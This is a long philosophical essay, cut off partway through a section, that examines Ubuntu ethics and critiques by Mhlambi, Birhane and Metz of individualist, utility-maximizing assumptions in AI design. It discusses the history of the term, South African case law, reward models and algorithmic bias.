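# Ubuntu and the rational individual in AI: the case for aligning AI with communal relationships

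## What Ubuntu is and what it is set against

Ubuntu is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as Zulu, Xhosa and Ndebele. In everyday speech it means something like humanity or humaneness, and people who have it are generous, considerate and ready to share. Philosophers also use the word for the ethical view that one becomes a person through other persons. Some African philosophers and AI ethicists now draw on that view to criticize how engineers design artificial intelligence. They argue that AI systems rest on a picture of people as separate individuals who each want to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. They want designers to start from relationships between people instead.

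### The maxim and the word

Ubuntu is usually summed up in a proverb, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*. It literally means "a person is a person through people", and English writers mostly translate it as "a person is a person through other persons". The noun *ubuntu* has the same root as *umuntu* ("a person"), *-ntu*, with a prefix that forms abstract nouns, much as "-ity" turns "human" into "humanity".

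The proverb is hard to dispute as a remark about how people grow up, since nobody learns to speak, reason or plan without others. Ethicists usually mean something stronger by it, an idea called acquired personhood. They hold that one earns the status of a person by treating others well, so someone who lives cruelly or selfishly is not a person in the full sense. The fact that we learn from others does not by itself establish this, or show that our highest duty is to live in harmony with them.

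The other slogan, "I am because we are", comes from *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), where the Kenyan theologian and philosopher John Mbiti used it to sum up the individual's place in traditional African societies. He was describing kinship across the continent. Writers on Ubuntu later took up the phrase, and some now wrongly offer it as the literal translation of the word.

Many other African languages have a related noun: *hunhu* in Shona, *botho* in Sotho and Tswana, *umundu* in Kikuyu, *bumuntu* in Sukuma and Haya, *vumuntu* in Tsonga, and *gimuntu* in Kongo. Authors often take such lists as evidence that one idea runs through sub-Saharan Africa under different names. But in his doctoral thesis, *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice* (Aarhus University, 2013), the philosopher Christian Gade points out that nobody has properly investigated what speakers of these languages mean by their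 terms, whether they agree among themselves, or whether the meanings have changed over time.

Even within South Africa, Gade found no single definition of ubuntu. He interviewed South Africans of African descent between 2008 and 2010 and also reviewed what others had written. Some defined ubuntu as a moral quality of a person, others as a philosophy, an ethic or a worldview on which persons are interconnected. They also disagreed about who counts as a person. Some included every human being, while others included only black people, only those whom a community has incorporated into personhood, or only those who behave acceptably. Gade's interviews do not establish how common each view is, but they rule out the assumption that "a person is a person through other persons" automatically covers everybody.

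### From a quality of character to a philosophy

Gade searched the full text of Google Books and found 31 texts from before 1950 that use the word "ubuntu". Scholars had previously dated its first written uses to the second half of the twentieth century. In the oldest text, from 1846, the word appears in the Epistle of Jude. In all 31 texts, ubuntu seems to be a human quality. Early glosses include "human nature" (1850), "goodness of nature" (1861) and "virtue" (1918).

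The glosses in this record are short and can be ambiguous, since a word like "humanity" can mean a virtue or the human race. Gade also believes that people of European descent wrote all the texts from before the 1950s. If so, a century of written evidence consists of outsiders' attempts to translate a word that Africans used in speech, and we don't have those speakers' own fuller explanations of it.

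Ubuntu took on its broader meaning in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1963 Jordan Kush Ngubane, a South African writer, described ubuntu as the practice of being humane and said that the code behind it amounted to a philosophy of life. A few texts from the 1970s equate it with "African humanism". In 1980 Stanlake Samkange, a nationalist politician and former professor of African history, and a co-author also named Samkange published *Hunhuism or Ubuntuism*, the first book on the subject that Gade could find. Rhodesia was about to become Zimbabwe under majority rule, and the Samkanges offered the new state an indigenous political philosophy in place of capitalism or Marxism. They derived specific policies from it: a government of national unity, friendly relations with neighbouring states, and a mixture of state, communal and individual property. Gade could find no trace of the doctrine in Zimbabwean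 law.

The proverb was linked to the word ubuntu even later. The earliest text in which Gade found the two together is a 1992 text about the humiliation of black passengers in South African taxis. The link became common only after 1993, and Gade gives part of the credit to the philosopher Augustine Shutte, who published *Philosophy for Africa* that year. The book explored the proverb at length but, as far as Gade could see, used the word ubuntu in only one sentence. In a foreword to the 1995 American edition, Shutte presented it as a book about ubuntu. He later wrote to Gade that he could not remember where he had first heard the word.

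Gade counted 57 occurrences of the word in Google Books for 1992, 194 for 1993 and 832 for 1997. The larger figures for later years are poor evidence because a Linux operating system called Ubuntu came out in 2004. His dates are also provisional. When he first published this history in 2011, he knew of no link between the word and the proverb before 1993, and the 1992 text turned up later.

Gade calls both waves of writing, the Zimbabwean and the South African, narratives of return. Leaders of newly independent African states had told such stories since the late 1950s. In them, a good society existed before colonial rule, intruders damaged it, and the new nation should recover its values. His main example is Julius Nyerere's *ujamaa*, or "familyhood", in Tanzania. Gade raises the possibility that the link with the proverb caught on because an idea of interconnectedness was useful against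 apartheid, the doctrine of separateness, but he declines to guess at motives. Wim van Binsbergen goes further in *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society* (2001), arguing that the philosophy is an academic reconstruction, made at a distance, of ideas that do inform parts of village and family life today but whose age is hard to gauge.

A moral theory that scholars assembled in the 1990s can be as sound as an ancient one, so this history does not count against the ethic itself. It does weaken arguments that base a duty on what Africans have believed since time immemorial, because there is very little written evidence for claims about beliefs that old. An author will do better to defend the duty on its merits.

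### Ubuntu in South African law

The South African politicians who negotiated the end of apartheid put the word into the country's interim constitution of 1993. In its Epilogue, on national unity and reconciliation, they wrote that the country's divisions could now be addressed because there was "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". The same passage promised amnesty for political crimes, and Parliament later gave the Truth and Reconciliation Commission the job of granting it. The negotiators did not define ubuntu, and Gade could not discover who had proposed it. A former member of parliament asked people who had taken part in the talks, but none could remember. The final constitution of 1996 does not contain the word.

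Judges kept ubuntu alive. South Africa's new Constitutional Court began hearing its first case, *S v Makwanyane*, on 15 February 1995. It heard three days of argument on whether the death penalty was lawful, according to *The first hearing*, the Court's own account. A trial court had sentenced two men to death for four murders. The country had carried out no executions since 1989, but between 300 and 400 people were on death row. On 6 June the eleven judges unanimously struck down the death penalty.

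In *The State versus T Makwanyane and M Mchunu* (1995), several judges of the Constitutional Court of South Africa gave separate reasons, relying on ubuntu to very different degrees. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, wrote the main judgment. He relied on the rights to life, dignity and equality and on the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, and he found no proof that execution deters murder better than long imprisonment. He turned to ubuntu when discussing retribution. He conceded that the Epilogue was mainly about political reconciliation, but said a society true to ubuntu would want to prevent crime and would not kill criminals to get even. Johann Kriegler also rejected the death penalty, but on the right to life alone, saying that the judges' discipline was law, not ethics or philosophy. Tholakele Madala held that ubuntu "permeates the Constitution generally" and carries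 ideas of humaneness, social justice and fairness.

Pius Langa gave the fullest explanation. He wrote that ubuntu is a culture that stresses communality and the interdependence of a community's members. Each person is entitled to unconditional respect, dignity and acceptance from the others, and has a duty to give them the same. In this culture, another person's life is at least as valuable as one's own. Langa applied this to murderers too, because he thought the test of a commitment to rights is whether it protects "the worst among us".

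The judges used a communal ethic to protect individuals whom much of the public wanted dead, so Ubuntu does not have to mean that the group's wishes override the individual. But Langa also quoted Tanzania's Court of Appeal on how the rights of the individual and those of society limit each other, so the balance could favour society in another case. He described respect as owed by "members of the community such person happens to be part of". In a national constitution that phrase covers everyone in the country, but in other settings it leaves open what a community owes to a stranger.

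### What the label "African" claims

In his chapter of Beatrice Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, defines African values as beliefs about morality that many indigenous black peoples south of the Sahara have long held and many other societies have not. A value can be African in this sense even if some Africans reject it and some non-Africans hold it, just as baseball can be called American even though some Americans don't play it and some Japanese people do. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion discourse*, likewise say that Ubuntu's relational approach is not unique to Africa, and they compare it with the golden rule of treating others as you would like to be treated.

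Metz turns to African ethics because he thinks people in a long-standing tradition have probably noticed something true about human life, and that others can learn from it. His arguments therefore have to persuade people who do not share the tradition. His reason is not that African societies should get African rules, since majorities can be wrong about morality, as nineteenth-century Americans were about slavery.

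Ubuntu is a family of views on which relationships with others are central to being a person and to acting well. The views differ about which relationships these are, how far they outrank individual claims, and who belongs. In Metz's version, the relationships that matter combine sharing a way of life with caring for each other's good.

### Preferences, expected utility and reward models

The opposing outlook uses more exact terms. In economics and decision theory, a preference is a ranking, so preferring tea to coffee means ranking tea higher when choosing between them. Theorists normally require the ranking to cover every pair of options and contain no circles, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. Utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that higher-ranked outcomes get higher numbers.

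Most choices have uncertain results, and for these the standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* a possible outcome, p(o | a) the probability of that outcome if one takes the action, and u(o) its utility. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if following this rule.

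Metz illustrates everyday reasoning of this kind with a commuter choosing between a bicycle and a car. To put numbers on a simple version, suppose she rates a dry ride at 10, a wet ride at 2, and the drive at 6 whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is 0.3, cycling has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so she should cycle. If the chance is 0.6, cycling comes to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so she should drive. But if she lowers the drive's rating to 5 because her exhaust harms her neighbours' lungs, she should cycle even at that chance of rain, since 5.2 is more than 5. The rule works the same way whether she cares about her own comfort or about other people.

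The numbers express one person's ranking, and their scale is arbitrary, since multiplying them all by ten would change none of her decisions. We therefore need a further assumption about how to compare people before we can set her 10 beside a neighbour's. Utilitarians need such an assumption because they hold that the right act is the one that brings about the most good for everyone. They usually use "utility" to mean well-being, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences, and not just a position in someone's ranking. Metz gives a fair account of why utilitarianism attracts programmers. It seems to capture rational choice, counts everybody equally, and looks like something one can code.

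Developers of AI chatbots use preferences more directly. In one widely used method, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices a separate program, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score. The usual formula linking scores to choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person picks A is:

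P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, since only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers with a high expected score, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In effect, they apply the expected-utility rule with the reward model's score in place of utility.

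It is less clear whose utility this is. The raters are mostly not the people who will use the chatbot, and they often follow guidelines the company wrote. The model also puts all their judgments on a single scale. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the model fits a gap of about 1 between the two answers' scores, whether the other 27 chose carelessly or belong to a community that finds answer A insulting.

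### Three claims about individual rationality

The idea of "the rational individual" contains at least three claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others. Critics of individualism in AI often treat them as one doctrine.

The reasoner claim holds that the capacity to think and decide is what makes someone a person, and that she has this capacity independently of her ties to others. Metz notes that Western philosophers tend to ground human dignity in autonomy, a capacity of this sort. Acquired personhood directly contradicts the reasoner claim.

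The maximizing claim is that choosing rationally means taking the option with the highest expected utility. It includes no view of what choosers are or what they should care about, and a charity or a chess program can satisfy it as well as a person can.

The single-user claim is that an AI system's alignment target, meaning what the system is designed to serve, should be one individual's preferences, normally the user's. Someone might accept this for practical reasons, for instance because they don't trust the company to decide what is good for them, or because the user is the one who can complain.

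Kantians accept the reasoner claim but reject the maximizing claim, because they forbid using a person merely as a means, even to bring about the best result. Utilitarians accept the maximizing claim but reject the single-user claim. In Metz's example, a utilitarian's self-driving car would not favor its driver over pedestrians. An engineer who thinks human beings are thoroughly social may still build an assistant that acts only for its user, much as a lawyer acts for a client.

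An objection to one of the claims may therefore not affect the others. If people become reasoners only in the company of others, the reasoner claim is doubtful, but a parent can still maximize expected utility on behalf of a family. The duties Langa described bear on the single-user claim because they are owed to other members of the community, not only to the person giving instructions. Gwagwa and colleagues have a different target, a Western habit of centring AI governance and medical ethics on the individual's autonomy. A doctor can respect a patient's decision to refuse treatment without thinking that the refusal best satisfies her preferences. Metz argues against maximizing on everyone's behalf, which leaves open whether an assistant may serve one user alone.

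## The argument that AI copies a mistaken picture of the person

Sabelo Mhlambi, a technologist who has held fellowships at Harvard and Stanford, argues that AI developers inherited a mistaken Western idea of what makes someone a person. He made the case in *From Rationality to Relationality*, a discussion paper that Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy published in 2020. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist then at University College Dublin, published a separate argument in 2021. She mainly criticizes the belief that one can understand people by standing back from them and looking for patterns in data.

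### Mhlambi's argument, step by step

Mhlambi starts from the history of philosophy and ends with a view about how to govern AI. The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality* reprints the passage in which he gives the history, and Connor Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, went through the whole paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Western thinkers made rationality the essence of personhood, so that to be a person was to be able to reason.
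2. They and their societies did not credit everyone with reason. Racism and sexism kept many people from full status as persons, and so from a full part in economic and political life.
3. AI developers took over this view of the person when they set out to build machines with human-like abilities. The old exclusions therefore shape the data, the making of the systems and what the systems do.
4. Because machines look rational, people overlook how uncritically they imitate discriminatory patterns in their data.
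5. Ubuntu offers a better measure. Someone is a person through relationships, and becomes more completely one by serving the community.
6. Systems that watch people and reduce them to data points separate them from the community, and so violate their personhood.
7. Those who govern AI should therefore judge it by what it does to the connections among people.

In *From Rationality to Relationality*, a short notice of the paper, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center puts the conclusion strongly, describing the harms AI causes as in essence violations of relational personhood. If so, a biased loan decision and a hidden camera are wrong for the same underlying reason.

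Mhlambi measures conduct against three pillars of Ubuntu: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. His "social harmony" is looser than the combination of shared life and mutual care in Metz's theory. In a 2019 talk quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019), he said that humans are interconnected and that creating and keeping social harmony takes cooperation. According to Wright, the pillars depend on one another, and someone who harms even one of them can lose their personhood. Mhlambi calls the wrongdoer *akumu-Ntu lowo*, "not a person", though the wrongdoer is still biologically human and can regain personhood. Wright suggests that the phrase might also fit a machine whose bias marginalizes a community, though whether a machine could be a person at all is a separate question.

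This is a demanding test. Suppose a hospital program shortens waiting times by pooling patients' records. It helps social progress but intrudes on privacy, which Mhlambi counts as part of dignity. Someone applying the pillars still has to decide how much intrusion is too much. Mhlambi would leave such decisions to a process of agreement. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A*, he accepts that building AI this way will often be slow because looking for fairness and consensus takes time.

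He also appeals to the etymology of *ubuntu*, taking *ubu-* to indicate being and becoming and *-ntu* to evoke a continuous process of becoming a person. However, the prefix ordinarily just forms abstract nouns, so the etymology can illustrate the view but isn't a reason to accept it.

### Menkiti and personhood as an achievement

The best-known philosophical source for the idea that personhood comes by degrees is Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher who taught at Wellesley College. Birhane cites his "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984) when she introduces ubuntu. Menkiti observed that Western philosophers usually define a person by some feature an individual could have alone, such as reason, will or memory. He called this a minimal definition and described the African one as maximal. On the African view, as he presents it, a newborn is human but not yet a person.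 She becomes one over time, as the community takes her in through its rites and she carries out the duties of each stage of life, though she can also fail to become one.

Menkiti offered habits of speech and mourning as evidence. English speakers can call a baby "it" but not an adult. In the societies he described, people mourn a small child with little ritual and an old person with a great deal. The dead remain persons as long as the living remember them by name, and after that they too become an "it". He added that such societies organize themselves around duties, while Western societies start from the rights of individuals.

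Age and ritual matter less in Mhlambi's version than whether someone has harmed the community. But both versions raise a difficulty for his criticism of the West. He objects to rationality partly because powerful people used it to deny that others were persons. Acquired personhood also ranks people, and some of the South Africans Gade interviewed counted as persons only those whom a community had incorporated.

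A defender can answer that people lose personhood through their own conduct, which they can change, whereas nobody can escape other people's prejudice against their sex or race by reasoning well. This answer helps only if the community's standards of conduct are fair. If neighbours expect a wife to obey her husband, they will see a woman who refuses as failing as a person. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied to Menkiti partly because he thought Menkiti gave the community too much power over the individual.

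The theory becomes safer if one separates acquired personhood from moral standing, which means being owed moral duties directly. Calling someone "not a person" is then a severe rebuke, but they keep every basic protection. Langa needed this distinction in *Makwanyane* because he held that even murderers have a claim to respect. Mhlambi seems to want it too, since human dignity is one of his pillars. But if everyone has dignity however they behave, it must rest on something that people do not have to earn. Western philosophers proposed reason for this role, so an Ubuntu theorist has to propose something better.

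### Whether a bad history makes a bad design

Even if Mhlambi is right that Western societies used rationality to exclude people, it doesn't follow that a system built today is badly designed. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation and regression, were eugenicists, but epidemiologists now use the same methods to measure how discrimination affects health.

History matters more when it has left traces in the data. If a company hired mostly men for many years, its records of successful employees will mostly describe men, and a program trained on those records will learn to favour men. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool for this reason. This can happen even if nobody involved holds any belief about rationality and personhood, and an investigator can trace the harm to later applicants back through the records to past exclusion. Step 4 of the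 argument is therefore sound even if step 3 is not, and the evidence for it is much better.

Step 3 also depends on "rationality" meaning the same thing throughout the argument. The history in steps 1 and 2 concerns the reasoner claim, that the capacity to think is what makes someone a person. AI researchers mostly use the word differently. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the best expected result, given what it knows. That is the maximizing claim, and a developer could reject all Enlightenment beliefs about persons and still build agents that maximize.

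Mhlambi might reply that the two senses are connected in practice, because a culture that prizes reason above all will be too quick to admire machines that calculate. This claim about public attitudes is plausible, and it would support more suspicion of AI systems, but it would not show that maximizing is the wrong way to build them.

His examples hardly involve the single-user claim, that an AI system should serve one person's preferences. Wright's summary gives the example of predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime from police data. The system does not serve the people it describes, who might well prefer that the police leave them alone and have not been asked. "Individualism" here means treating each person as a separate set of facts, and a system can do that while ignoring what any of them want. An argument against individualism in this sense does not by itself count against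 an assistant that pays close attention to its user's wishes.

Steps 5 to 7 don't depend on this history. Someone who accepts that people are persons through relationships can condemn mass surveillance however it came about. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that writers on AI often list familiar harms, introduce Ubuntu as the remedy, and never show how it changes the analysis. This criticism partly applies to Mhlambi, because a liberal who has never heard of Ubuntu also objects to secret surveillance. But he adds a claim that such a liberal might not make. As Wright reports it, separating a person from the community weakens both, so surveillance can wrong a community as well as each of its members.

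### Data colonialism

Mhlambi applies the argument to two practices that other scholars had already named. Surveillance capitalism is the business of recording as much of people's behaviour as possible to predict and influence it. Data colonialism is the idea that companies now take data from people much as colonial powers took land, labour and raw materials, and rearrange social life to suit themselves. Mhlambi compares the search for data to the colonial search for markets. Industrial Britain needed new markets for its goods, and colonizers in southern Africa created a demand for technology in the name of progress. Companies now need new sources of data to train their algorithms, and they justify the search in the name of computing.

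Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports Mhlambi's view that Facebook, Amazon and Google prolong neo-colonialism by making people permanently dependent on their products and infrastructure. New African leaders used that term for the outside dominance that continued after independence, when colonial rule had left their countries with economies built on unskilled labour. Mhlambi says AI makes matters worse because it moves power and resources, now in the form of data, from marginalized communities to people who are already rich. In a talk that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized, he also objected that big corporations design AI for the places where they are based and then expect it to work everywhere.

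The parallel between data and land works better as a description of who ends up with control. A company that copies a farmer's records does not take them away from her, but it can combine them with millions of others and sell her the resulting product, while she can do very little with hers alone. A separate summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that companies mining data in Africa leave out groups whose data have little commercial value. This seems at first to contradict the charge, but the two are compatible if the problem is control. A community can suffer both when companies take its data and when they have no use for its data, if somebody else decides in each case.

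None of this depends on how the companies understand the person. Samuel Segun comes closer to the cause in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence*, where he writes that communitarian values and an African idea of dignity may conflict with companies' basic motive for adopting AI. A firm that believed in Ubuntu's account of personhood would still face pressure from investors and competitors.

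### Relational autonomy

Mhlambi later turned from personhood to autonomy. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, he and the philosopher Simona Tiribelli (2023) note that under many AI ethics frameworks, developers should respect people's autonomy, understood as rational self-determination. Someone is autonomous in this sense if she works out for herself what to do and acts on it. Mhlambi and Tiribelli think this mainly liberal idea misses many ways of violating autonomy, along with harms that go back to colonization. They propose to rebuild the principle of respect for autonomy on relational autonomy, drawing on moral philosophy and Ubuntu.

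Relational autonomy is the view that relationships form and sustain the capacity to govern one's own life. In the weaker version, relationships affect this capacity causally. Children learn to make decisions from people who take them seriously, and adults can lose the ability under abuse. In the stronger version, certain relationships are part of what autonomy is. On this version, a contented slave who thinks clearly and endorses his life is still not autonomous, because his master can overrule him at any moment.

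Suppose a foreign company's app is the only practical way for a market trader to find customers and send money home. She reads the terms, understands that the company will collect her data, and accepts. If autonomy is informed choice, the company has respected hers. On the stronger relational view it has not, because she is in no position to refuse or bargain, and a clearer consent form would not change that. She needs a competing service, a traders' association that can negotiate, or a law that limits what the company may ask for.

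Many liberals would agree. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires an adequate range of options as well as the ability to choose among them. The criticism therefore applies to the thin version of autonomy common in consent forms and corporate principles, but less to liberal philosophy at its best. Relational autonomy also carries a risk. An official who can say that a woman's choice is not really hers because her relationships are bad may feel free to overrule her. Defenders can avoid this by using the theory to improve people's circumstances and never to override their decisions, but they have to add that restriction.

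Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, extends the argument beyond Africa. She considers Ubuntu alongside Māori knowledge and ethics and the *Az Mapu* ethics of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina. She finds that mainstream AI ethics largely omits these traditions' ideas of personhood and identity, and that current ways of designing and using AI undermine them. She proposes "Two-Eyed Seeing", an Indigenous approach that uses the strengths of Indigenous and Western knowledge together.

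The word "relational" becomes less informative as the comparison takes in more traditions. The political philosopher Dorothea Gädeke asks what African, feminist, Chinese, and possibly Marxist and Christian approaches have in common if all of them count as relational, and what separates them from other approaches. Two traditions can both put relationships first and still disagree about whether elders may decide for the young. Someone who draws on both views would still need a way to choose between them when they conflict.

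### Birhane on prediction

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, developed ideas that she had presented at a Black in AI workshop in *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019). She also argues for a shift "from rational to relational" and cites Mhlambi's paper, but by rationality she means the conviction that detached reasoning gives the best knowledge. She traces this conviction through Plato, Descartes and Newton to data science, where people treat a dataset as a neutral record of the world even though somebody chose what to measure, cleaned the data and removed the context. The conviction is about method, so a researcher could hold it while studying whole villages, and it differs from all three claims about the rational individual.

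Ubuntu is only one of Birhane's sources, and she spends little time on it. She relies more on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who distinguishes book learning from wisdom gained from experience, and on Hanne De Jaegher, a philosopher of cognitive science who compares knowing people to loving them. Birhane takes four principles from these sources. It matters who does the knowing, so work should begin with the people a system harms most. There is no single correct description that engineers could restore by removing bias. Researchers should understand why a pattern exists before using it to predict. Data science also changes the society it describes.

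The third principle depends on an argument that prediction repeats past injustice. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police send 20 patrols to one and 10 to the other, and each patrol records one offence a month. A program trained on these records forecasts twice as much crime in the first district and recommends sending two-thirds of the patrols there, the same share as before. Next month's records will match the forecast. Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whom Birhane cites, tested this in 2016 by running a predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

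Birhane connects this problem with Bayesian statistics, which revises prior beliefs in light of evidence. She says such models are prone to amplify stereotypes, and quotes a warning that evidence will confirm what you already believe unless you look hard for other explanations. In the policing example, the fault lies with the analyst, who didn't look for other explanations. An analyst who asked how the records came about would divide offences by patrols, find one per patrol in both districts, and conclude that crime was equal. So Birhane is right that asking why a pattern exists can prevent an injustice. But asking also leads to a better prediction, by ordinary statistical reasoning, so understanding and prediction are less opposed than her contrast between relational and rational suggests.

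Better statistics would not help in every case. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of a minority. Accounting for income, assets, education and credit history removes the gap, and members of the minority really are less likely to repay, because discrimination at school and at work has left them poorer. The prediction is accurate, and it perpetuates the earlier injustice. People disagree about whether such an algorithm is biased, and the article argues against imposing the egalitarian answer. Birhane cares less about whether to call it biased than about what the bank does next. She would have the bank ask why the gap exists before using it to turn people away.

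### Working through a case: detecting pedestrians

Birhane's fullest example is software that detects pedestrians in images. Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern (2019) had people label the pedestrians in a large collection of driving scenes as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned, then compared how well standard models detected each group. The models detected lighter-skinned pedestrians with higher precision. Neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap.

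An engineer would normally treat this as a training defect and add more images of darker-skinned people or give those images more weight. Birhane thinks this doesn't go far enough. She wants developers to ask first what the product is for, who benefits from it and who gets hurt. With a self-driving car, the passengers get most of the benefit and pedestrians take the risk. Starting with those most harmed would mean starting with darker-skinned pedestrians, many of whom may never ride in such a car. Birhane lists no remedies, but these pedestrians could reasonably ask for lower speeds where people walk, or for a maximum error rate that the cars must meet for every skin tone before they reach public roads.

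They would also want the engineer's repair, since a pedestrian needs the car to detect her. But if the police put the same software in street cameras, more accurate detection of darker-skinned people could make their lives worse. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases and only the use differs, which is a good reason to accept Birhane's order of questions.

Some of her conclusions from the case go beyond the evidence. She writes that such systems take whiteness as "the ideal mode of being", but the experiment measured unequal performance and did not examine anyone's ideals. The inequality is serious even without that interpretation, because a car that fails to detect someone can kill them.

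### Birhane's critics

Mimi St Johns makes the most direct attack in *Against Relationality*. She agrees that Western rationality has long been connected with colonialism, but says Birhane reduces the West to it. European thinkers such as Wilhelm Dilthey put lived experience at the centre of their work well over a century ago, and Theodor Adorno, Max Horkheimer and Hannah Arendt criticized Western rationality from within. St Johns thinks Birhane borrows from this tradition while condemning it, and ignores the patriarchy and hierarchy in traditional African societies.

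The charge of borrowing is weaker than it looks. Birhane names the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin and several European scientists among her sources, and says that the divide between rational and relational is blurred. Bayrau and Chinganga, in *Introduction to GRACE's Discussion of Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Injustice"*, see her paper as a call to include neglected African philosophies, which does not require rejecting European ones. The charge about hierarchy is stronger, and some of Birhane's defenders share it. Julia Kwak and Nakeema Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, say that she passes over some complications of African relational ethics, including patriarchal hierarchies that African ethicists are contesting. They add that people have used Ubuntu to justify patriarchal, nationalist and anti-gay practices.

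St Johns also warns that lived experience can support very different politics. The German writer Ernst Jünger, an opponent of liberal democracy, built a 1922 book on his inner experience of the First World War. If experience is the main test of right and wrong, she argues, ethics becomes a contest between groups with different experiences. Birhane denies that she is a relativist and says only that definitions of fairness should stay open to revision, since what people regard as fair changes over time. But she does not say how to decide when two harmed groups disagree. In a poor district, for instance, some residents might oppose police cameras because they fear the police, while others want them because they fear burglars, and both groups could be speaking from experience.

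St Johns's objection about statistics has the most practical weight. She points out that without them nobody could show that Black women face the highest rate of pregnancy complications, and accuses Birhane of rejecting the data that reveal such harm. That overstates Birhane's position, since she relies on quantitative studies such as the pedestrian experiment to show that AI harms some groups more than others. But her view does contain a tension, because she gives the people most harmed special authority to recognize harm, and in her account of Collins's ideas statistics do not take precedence over a person's experience. A pedestrian can know from experience that a car nearly hit her, but not that the software misses people like her more often than others. Birhane acknowledges that algorithmic harms may be invisible to both designers and communities. Beginning with those most harmed therefore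 requires finding out who they are, which usually takes statistics.

To make the approach usable, Kwak and Stefflbauer propose that developers plan from the start for people whom algorithms often harm, as they do for users with disabilities under accessibility rules. They also think that analytic philosophers can supply definitions of terms such as "harm" and "responsibility". One example is the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or an auditor, that can impose consequences. Bovens's scheme makes developers accountable if they neglect the people Birhane tells them to think about first, although its usefulness depends on whether the harmed people have a place in the forum.

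### Which harms would remain

Removing individualism would not reduce several of the harms that Mhlambi and Birhane describe, which suggests that individualism does not cause them. The system in the patrol example forecasts crime by district and needs no data about any individual, yet it produces the same injustice. The pedestrian detector does not use anyone's preferences, and its makers could believe that people are thoroughly social and still train it on too few darker-skinned faces.

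The evidence from health care is mixed. Birhane cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program gave Black patients lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A version that predicted illness along with cost was much fairer, even though it still scored patients one at a time. But *Precision justice* presents the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's argument that the category of individual risk is itself part of the problem. She wants tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk. People using such tools would also ask why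 the health system spends less on Black patients, a question that a fairer score does not address.

Paying attention to relationships can also make surveillance worse. Social media companies already record who knows whom, and a list of someone's friends can reveal her politics or religion even if she has never mentioned either. An engineer told only that AI should treat people as connected could reasonably collect more of this data. Mhlambi's objection to surveillance therefore depends on his pillar of human dignity at least as much as on the claim that people are interconnected.

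Individualism does the most damage in matters of consent. When a man lets an app copy his address book, he hands over the names and numbers of hundreds of people who never agreed. If he takes a genetic test, it reveals facts about his brothers and children without their consent. Privacy rules that require each person's separate permission can work as intended and still leave all of these people exposed. Requiring the agreement of a family or village would protect them better, but someone would have to decide who speaks for the group.

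## Metz's ethic of communal relationship and his case against maximizing utility

Mhlambi's three pillars do not settle how much privacy a community may give up for faster hospital care, and Birhane does not explain whom to follow when two harmed groups disagree. Thaddeus Metz tries to supply what both lack, a single principle that separates right acts from wrong ones. He has also argued that designers should not program machines to maximize total well-being, though that argument depends very little on his principle.

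### How Metz chose a principle

Metz first set out the theory in a 2007 article, which he later revised for Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017). He began with twelve moral judgments and looked for the principle that best explains them all. Africans and Westerners share six: it is wrong to kill innocent people for money, to rape, to deceive, to steal, to break trust for a small gain, and to discriminate by race. The other six, he thinks, are more common south of the Sahara. By these judgments, it is wrong to make policy despite continuing dissent, to punish as retribution, to create wealth mainly by competing, to distribute it by individual rights instead of need, to ignore other people and communal customs, or to fail to marry and have children. Metz calls these tendencies and doesn't claim that every African shares them. To illustrate the duty to engage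 with others, he recounts a study of a convent where, after chores and prayers, the German nuns went on knitting or sewing while the African nuns talked, and each group thought the other morally lacking.

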